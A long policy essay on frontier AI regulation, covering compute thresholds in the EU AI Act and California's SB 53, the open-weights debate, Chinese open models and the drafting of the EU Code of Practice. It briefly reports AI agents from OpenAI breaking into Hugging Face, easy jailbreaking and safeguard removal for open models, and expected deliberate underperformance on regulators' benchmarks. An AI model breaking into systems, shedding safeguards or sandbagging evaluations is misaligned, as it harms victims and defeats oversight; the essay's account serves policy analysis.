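A fixed compute threshold covers more new models each year. A threshold tied to the largest existing model covers about 15 new models every year, which is much easier for a regulator to staff for. Kumar and Manning did not conclude that the relative threshold is better. If some fixed level of ability is dangerous, a model does not become safe because someone else has trained a bigger one.

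They checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every actual count. This is limited evidence of accuracy, since they had used data from the same years to build the method. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 and the count was 24, though they had given it the size of that year's largest training run.

The totals also don't measure how many models the AI Act regulates. They include some models that are available only in China, and some that generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But the database covers only models that are notable in some way, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model might acquire duties of its own.

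### Measuring, verifying and updating the EU's line

The Commission needed advice on these problems to run the system it had been given. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published a study on compute by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), one of several outside studies in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Heim and Sevilla were co-authors. The study shows that the Commission sought advice from researchers who had helped to make the case for thresholds, although it did not have to follow that advice.

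Erben and colleagues described two ways to measure training compute. The parameter-based method uses the formula above. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Neither method is reliable for every design, so they called for standard methods.

Having two methods also helps verification, because their results should roughly agree. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line, but records show that it ran 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At the speed Clark assumed, those chips would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations. The developer may have a good explanation, such as several abandoned experiments, but a fivefold gap would justify asking for one. If a developer declares nothing, there is no declared figure to compare. For such cases, Erben and colleagues discussed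 protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which would involve the hardware controls that researchers had proposed earlier.

A regulator also needs to know when a developer should report. The AI Act requires notification once a developer knows that a model will exceed the compute threshold, but plans can change during training. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report when they commit resources to pre-training, which would give officials weeks or months to prepare before a model exists to test. They also asked for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

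Finally, the study proposed a system for updating the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The Commission has not used that power to change the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and national governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens more models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated Act of July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still set it at 10^25, and there has been no sign of a change since.

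The compute threshold is harder to change in California. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If that rate holds, the requirement after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6^t:

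| Years later | Ability that first took 10^25 | Ability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match a model trained at the American threshold with 10^25 operations. After two years it would need 2.8 × 10^24, well below even the EU's threshold. At Clark's prices, the cost would drop from $104 million to about $3 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The sixfold rate is an average, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall more slowly or more quickly. But even a threefold yearly gain would reduce the requirement ninefold in two years. Heim and Koessler's word "gradually" does not fit a change this large when a major law takes years to pass.

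A statement from Anthropic shows that the problem has already arisen. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator noted that Anthropic had clarified that the figure includes post-training. A reader replied that Kaplan's statement would still be true if the company's largest models had used more.

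Some models at the frontier of AI were therefore outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model about a year after California enacted the law. The law can still apply to Anthropic, which remains a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, one model above the compute threshold. A rival that reached the same ability using only models below the threshold might have no duties under the law. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover such models, but Kaplan did not give a compute figure for each one.

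Kaplan's article also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which complicates any count of models. Databases depend on such estimates because most leading developers no longer publish the details that the formula requires. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, but without company figures, outsiders can't tell exactly how many there are. Their median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 looks more doubtful, at least if other companies have become as efficient as Anthropic.

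There are therefore reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. More companies can afford to train models above it, which is a reason to raise it, especially as the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the median forecast is roughly right, that is about two models above the threshold for each member of staff. Models below the threshold are also becoming more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler listed both considerations in 2024, along with how well society can defend itself and what testing reveals about models of a given size. No single number can address both, so legislators who mainly want to watch the most advanced developers should let the threshold rise with the frontier, and those who fear a particular capability should let it fall as that capability takes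 less compute to achieve.

### Capability tests, developer size and number of users

Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do. Heim and Koessler agreed that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but a developer cannot test a model before it exists. A law based only on tests would also need a first filter to decide who must run them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If good tests are scarce, a legal line that depends on a test score will be easy to dispute.

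*Effective compute* adjusts the existing measure for gains in efficiency. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a training run of 10^25 operations at the end of that year would count as 6 × 10^25. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability. But each company has its own efficiency improvements and usually keeps them secret, so a regulator would have to rely on disputed estimates or inspect the methods itself.

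Another possibility is *loss*. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pre-training, so it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Both men were discussing voluntary limits on the pace of development, not a legal definition.

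*Developer size* is easier to check, and SB 53 already combines it with compute. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a company that meets the law's compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties. The revenue test exempts small firms from these duties, but it also exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold very little, even if its model is as dangerous as any other.

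A test based on spending, like the one in Michigan's bill, would cover that company. By Clark's estimate, $100 million bought about 10^26 operations in 2024, so the two kinds of threshold were roughly equivalent at first. The gap between them grows as chips improve, because the same money buys more operations each year. Spending tests also have the main weakness of compute tests, because a more efficient developer can reach the same capability with less money.

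The *number of users* measures how many people a model's failure would affect. It is useful for harms such as biased advice or an outage at a service that many businesses depend on. It is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which may need only one user, and nobody knows the number until after release. The AI Act sensibly uses it only to supplement compute.

| Measure | Available before training? | Models it is likely to miss |
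|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Efficient models with dangerous abilities |
| Capability tests | No | Models that nobody tests properly |
| Effective compute | Partly | Models trained with undisclosed improvements |
| Developer revenue | Yes | Models from well-funded companies with few sales |
| Training cost | Yes | Cheap models with dangerous abilities |
| Number of users | No | Dangerous models that few people use |

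The most promising arrangement is a low compute threshold that triggers little more than notification and basic testing, with heavier duties depending on the test results. It would miss fewer efficient models than a high threshold and would cost developers of harmless models relatively little. The regulator would also need the power to add individual models that fall below the threshold, as the European Commission already has. The main weakness is staffing, because the regulator would need enough people to review even brief notifications.

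California is now reconsidering which companies its AI rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

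## 2023 to 2026: whether model weights should be open

A compute threshold covers large models whether their developers keep the weights private or publish them. Publishing creates a further problem, because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### What a release allows

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own computers without sending data to its developer. A hospital, for example, can use the model on patient records it is not allowed to share. Users can also fine-tune the model, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that both the benefits and the risks of open models come from these freedoms.

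The developer cannot see what users do with their copies of the weights. It can ask a hosting site to delete the files, but people who already have them can pass them on, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

### GovAI's case for caution

In autumn 2023 a team led by GovAI argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) that some future models would be too risky to release with open weights, at least at first. The team accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm in software and AI, but thought this could change with models able to help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They conceded that existing models had arguably not reached that point.

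Seger and colleagues devoted much of their argument to comparing open models with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open web server, volunteers can usually write a fix, and most users want to install it. A flaw in a model takes longer to study and is harder to fix, and companies that have built products on the model may never adopt the corrected version. A criminal who benefits from the flaw will keep the old copy. They therefore expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved.

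They suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness. In a *staged release*, the developer gives access to larger and larger groups and watches for problems. With *structured access*, researchers and auditors can study a model in depth while the developer keeps the weights. Seger and colleagues also proposed giving the public more say in how companies develop AI, since one argument for openness is that it spreads control. They wanted developers to assess what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. When the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to enforce safety measures, through licences or fines if necessary.

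Under these alternatives, the developer or a government decides who gets access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, so other scientists cannot repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior that include abuse.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues asked what risk open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines, without claiming that open models were safe. They called this added risk *marginal risk*. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads adds little marginal risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

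Their method has six steps. The example below applies them to phishing, with invented numbers.

1. *Threat.* The analyst identifies the attacker and the method. Here, a small gang sends employees emails that seem to come from their managers, in order to steal passwords.
2. *Existing risk.* The gang already writes 100 such emails a day by hand.
3. *Existing defences.* Mail filters stop 90 per cent of them, so 10 arrive.
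4. *Marginal risk.* With an open model the gang can send 1,000 emails a day, and 100 arrive. With a closed model it could send only 600, because the provider keeps closing its accounts, and 60 would arrive. The open model therefore adds 90 emails compared with writing by hand, but only 40 compared with the closed model.
5. *Ease of defence.* If better filters stop 95 per cent, 50 emails arrive with the open model and 30 with the closed one. The difference falls to 20.
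6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* All this assumes that filters catch AI-written emails as easily as human ones. If they stop only 80 per cent, the difference between the open and closed models rises to 80.

The result depends heavily on the comparison and on the quality of the defences, which is why people could disagree so much about the danger of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. That criticism is fair for models available in 2024, but Seger and colleagues were mainly writing about more capable models that did not exist yet.

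Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and some of these models could run on a phone.

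Their 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which all had an interest in open models. The steps are still useful to someone who distrusts those companies, because an analyst who follows the steps has to state assumptions that others can challenge.

### How the Commerce Department used both papers

Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, opened a consultation in February 2024, received 332 comments and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out that July.

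NTIA cited Seger and colleagues for the technical argument that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that protections that work on a company's own servers are unreliable once the weights are public. It added that researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. NTIA took the framework for its analysis from Kapoor and colleagues, quoting their definition of marginal risk. This second paper had more effect on how officials reached their conclusion.

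NTIA noted that commenters generally supported a marginal-risk approach. This agreement was less independent than it looks, because employees of Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which all endorsed the approach, helped write the Kapoor paper. Bommasani and others also submitted a comment.

For a risk to count as marginal, NTIA required that it meet three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
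- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It also recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Commenters' estimates ranged from about six months to a year and a half, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

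This was close to what Kapoor and colleagues wanted in the short term, and it left room for the restrictions that Seger and colleagues expected some models to need. NTIA recognised that the main weakness of waiting was that proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was public. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. Most image generators were too small to meet its definition of a dual-use model, so some of the clearest evidence of marginal risk mostly concerned models outside the report's main subject.

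### The AI Act's partial exemption

The EU reached its own compromise in negotiations in December 2023, before the Kapoor paper appeared. Under Article 53 of the AI Act as adopted, providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Qualifying providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

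Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. This is sensible because weights reveal little about that data. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the compute threshold, so its provider is presumed to have the full set of duties even though anyone can download the model. The Act does not forbid releasing such a model, but the provider must assess and reduce the risks, which is harder when it cannot control the copies.

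GovAI states, without documentation, that the trilogue referred to the paper by Seger and colleagues. This could be true, since the paper came out about two months before the negotiators reached their deal, but the Act does not cite it. The Act denies the exemption to the most capable models, which fits the paper's advice but also follows from the two-tier structure that the negotiators were already discussing. GovAI's statement therefore remains claimed influence, as does its statement that the paper was the basis of a forthcoming report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

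### From American to Chinese open models

In 2024, NTIA worried that American open models would help China, because many of them were better than most closed models developed abroad. But it also thought open models could attract other countries to American technology. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the more optimistic view and told agencies to encourage open models, in the hope that they would become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights.

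By then Chinese companies were releasing strong open models, and by 2026 they led the field. The Republican chairmen of two congressional committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, and that six of them ranked above the best American open model (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

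The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese AI models to the cheap network hardware sold by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The committees examined three American companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, though it could switch away from most others almost at once. Anysphere built a coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI.

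The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the committees accept this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A Chinese developer also cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. The committees have a stronger point about tracing, since a company can adapt and rename a model and put it in a product without telling customers where it came from. Dependence could also become a problem if Chinese developers stop releasing their best models or start charging for them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which would probably disqualify those models from the EU's open-source exemption.

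The debate in Washington is now largely about whose open models Americans should use. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with limited waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a national effort to build American open models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill with similar aims.

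### Whether the test still gives the 2024 answer

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, can turn a software flaw into a working attack on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models, so they have an interest in that comparison. But CAISI, the US government's evaluator, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record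 for an open model.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably met all three of NTIA's conditions when it was released. It was easier to misuse than a well-guarded closed model, could do more than older hacking tools, and was more capable than the open-weight models already available. Bot Mutiny, citing the House document, reports that removing most of its remaining safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. The time to prepare had also shortened. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with this ability, only about five months earlier.

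Open models help defenders too. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used an earlier open model from Zhipu to contain the attack, according to *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026).

A greater marginal risk does not automatically justify an American ban on open weights. A ban would not have bound Zhipu, and NTIA had warned in 2024 that risks would persist if other countries allowed releases. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, an equally capable American model would add little risk under NTIA's third condition. The test is also flawed because ten releases could each be only slightly more dangerous than the last and all pass, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA saw part of the problem and said that existing unsafe models did not make it wise to release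 another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities as well as by how far they trail American ones.

Evidence outside cybersecurity remains patchy, and estimates of biological risk are disputed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm a model will do after people fine-tune it.

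The test therefore still gives little support for a general ban, but it does support delaying the release of a model that is clearly better at cyberattacks than every open one. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, giving it first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This resembled the staged release that Seger and colleagues had proposed. The defenders' head start ended when a rival published a comparable model.

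## 2024 to 2026: researchers draft and inform the EU's detailed rules

Article 55 of the AI Act devotes a few sentences to the extra duties for GPAI models with systemic risk. It does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days a company has to report an incident. The EU answered these questions in later documents, and researchers wrote much of the most important one, the Code of Practice.

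### Why the Act left the details for later

Negotiators agreed on these duties in late 2023, when few tests for dangerous capabilities existed. Amending an EU law can take years, so they left the details to instruments that officials can revise more easily. According to LawAI, these instruments include codes of practice, common rules, guidelines and harmonised standards.

EU product rules usually rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The law presumes that a company following one complies. Writing these standards tends to take years, and the GPAI duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. A code of practice could be ready sooner, so the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for it. If the code failed, the Commission could impose common rules of its own, which gave companies a reason to take part.

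The AI Office was new and needed outside expertise. Researchers who had until then commented on officials' drafts now wrote drafts themselves.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

In September 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including companies, academics and civil-society groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
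|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Several of them had produced research that shaped earlier debates. Bommasani led the Stanford paper on foundation models, Bengio co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Anderljung led *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and Leonie Koessler, co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds*, had been seconded to the AI Office, which would supervise companies.

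The chairs and vice-chairs published a draft, collected comments and then revised it. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions three channels for comments: an online survey, working-group meetings and workshops for providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave model developers privileged access. The drafters had good reason to hold the workshops, since only the developers knew in detail how they trained and tested their models, but that did not justify excluding other participants.

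### What changed between drafts

The first draft of the code came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The experts submitted the final code to the Commission on 10 July, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The legal deadline had passed more than two months earlier.

The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The third draft dropped automated research and discrimination, leaving four. It moved discrimination and threats to democracy to an appendix of risks that providers might consider. The drafters said they had "sharpened"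 the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The AI Act partly supports both sides. Its definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the drafters said, but its preamble names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. In March 2025, several MEPs who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the draft was rewriting what they had agreed. The final code partly addressed their complaint. Providers must now look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four are the only risks they must always assess.

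Companies lobbied throughout the drafting. Google and Meta publicly attacked the drafts in early 2025, and Google objected especially to compulsory testing by outsiders. The US government's mission to the EU also objected that April. The final code keeps outside testing but allows exceptions, which may reflect successful lobbying or ordinary compromise.

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version. The drop is a poor measure of how much the text weakened, because the drafters merged several commitments.

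### The research behind the Safety and Security chapter

The code's Safety and Security chapter builds on safety frameworks, written policies in which developers say what they test for and how they will respond to the results. METR promoted the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one.

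Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung distinguished two ways to write the "if" condition. A *capability threshold* describes what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A *risk threshold* states how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. They preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to help set them.

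The final code is close to this advice. For each of the four risks, a provider defines measurable *risk tiers*, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must say which safeguards each tier needs, and it may not go ahead with a model unless it judges the risks acceptable. If a company's tests showed that its new model had moved up a tier for cyberattacks, it would have to add the safeguards it had named in advance, such as account monitoring and stronger protection of the weights, before releasing the model.

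Anderljung helped write both the 2024 paper and the code, and Koessler worked at the AI Office, so the researchers' ideas could reach the text directly. But the companies' frameworks already had tiers and triggers, so the drafters could have taken the basic structure from those frameworks.

The four risks match, almost one for one, the dangerous capabilities that *Frontier AI Regulation* gave as examples in 2023. Most of them had also appeared in the AI Act's preamble and in President Biden's executive order before the drafting began. The 2023 list therefore proved durable, but the match does not show that Anderljung put it into the code.

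The code departs from the researchers' views on who should set the tiers. In 2025 Jonas Freund of GovAI led a survey with the OECD on thresholds for advanced AI. The experts surveyed generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds. Under the code, each company sets its own thresholds, although the AI Office can question them.

Turning a test result into a risk estimate is also hard. GovAI's Luca Righetti tried it for bioterrorism in December 2025. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so a different guess about severity would greatly change the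 expected number of deaths. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty.

The code requires *external evaluation*, in which qualified independent evaluators test the model. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few qualified evaluators. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed outside testing in 2023, and GovAI's survey that year had found almost unanimous support for outside audits.

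The Act itself requires *incident reporting*, and the code sets the deadlines. A provider has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The cybersecurity category includes events in which nobody gets hurt, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

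### The expert pool on classifying models

While the working groups drafted the code, other researchers studied which models the rules should cover. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The experts produced six studies, including the work on training compute by Erben and colleagues. The other five deal with what models can do, how they behave and who uses them. The centre's editors state that the studies give the authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

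#### Generality

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked how to tell whether a model displays "significant generality". They started with 14 cognitive abilities based on a theory of human intelligence and chose four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

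Their method, ADeLe, uses more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands. A model's score for an ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Burden and colleagues wanted the levels to reflect how many people could answer such questions, with about one person in 1,000 able to answer a level 3 question. Confirming the highest levels, however, would take an impractical number of volunteers.

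They then averaged the scores. OpenAI's o1 got 5.33, GPT-4o 3.90, the largest Llama 3.1 model 3.73 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.30. Burden and colleagues suggested that a threshold of about 4.0 matched most people's idea of a general-purpose model and gave GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o's average is just below that. The Llama model would also fail, even though its training compute puts it in the AI Act's upper tier. A much smaller model with 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, would pass with 4.13. The choice of threshold affected the results far more than the averaging method did.

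#### Modified models

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to decide when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has made a new one. Their method compares the two models' abilities and adds up the differences. Suppose the original scores 4.0, 3.8, 3.5 and 4.2 on four abilities, and the modified version scores 4.0, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.2. The differences add up to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the modified version would count as new if the legal limit were 0.5.

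As an alternative, Pacchiardi and colleagues described a measure that compares the models' answers question by question. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. The measure detects narrow changes, but its results depend heavily on the questions used. They preferred comparing abilities because the Act defines GPAI models by their breadth.

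Both methods require a lot of testing, so they considered quicker proxies, including the compute, data or money used for the modification. They warned that nobody had shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. Some kinds of fine-tuning need far fewer resources than others, and removing an ability is easier than adding one. They recommended experiments before anyone set a limit. They acknowledged that a model could keep the same abilities while its tendencies, and so its risks, changed.

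#### High-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren worked on the test for the upper tier in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They looked for one score that would summarise several benchmarks, or standard tests. Under the EU AI Act's preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

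They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). They then used *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. This first component accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models, and they treated it as a measure of general capability:

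Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks, which gives about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding. If GPT-4o set the threshold, as in this example, any model scoring at least 0.99 would have high-impact capabilities. The regulator would choose the reference model.

The results differ from the compute test in both directions. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored only 0.52, although its training compute is well above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, although its training compute was about a third of that threshold. This estimate, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is based on its published figures of 37 billion parameters used on each token and 14.8 trillion tokens.

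To save money, a provider could stop testing a model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues advised updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, because models soon reach top scores on any fixed test. They also expected some companies to underperform on purpose, and suggested that if the regulator got a substantially better result by the same method, the regulator's result should prevail.

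The trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues shows how easily a test can go wrong by accident. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. The researchers reported the failure and described the exercise as a proof of concept.

#### Safety benchmarks

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposed deciding which models belong in the upper tier by testing both their general ability and how readily they help with harmful requests, since the first does not show the second. All models would undergo a quick check for manipulation and loss of control, along with ability tests that need few resources. Only models that did well on the ability tests, showed a warning sign or had a high-risk use would go on to resource-intensive safety tests.

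Vanschoren found that tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Yet the code requires providers to assess all four risks. His proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A weak model that fails a safety test may be harmful without belonging in the upper tier.

#### Reach

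The last study, the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), examined how many people use a model. A slight political or cultural bias that may hardly affect one person could shift public opinion if millions of people consult the same model. The Act already presumes that a model has a high market impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

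Under the proposal, companies offering access to a model would report the number of its EU users every month, whether those users came through a website or other software. The regulator would add up all the companies' figures for each model. The researchers expected that companies with thousands of users would have to report, and that reach might count as a risk factor once a model had millions. They rejected surveys because people often don't know which model they are using.

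The proposal fits poorly with the code. If a model entered the upper tier because of its popularity, its provider would face duties mainly about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, even though the concern was bias. The researchers recognised this tension but thought most of the duties were general enough to cover bias.

### What the guidelines of July 2025 adopted

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

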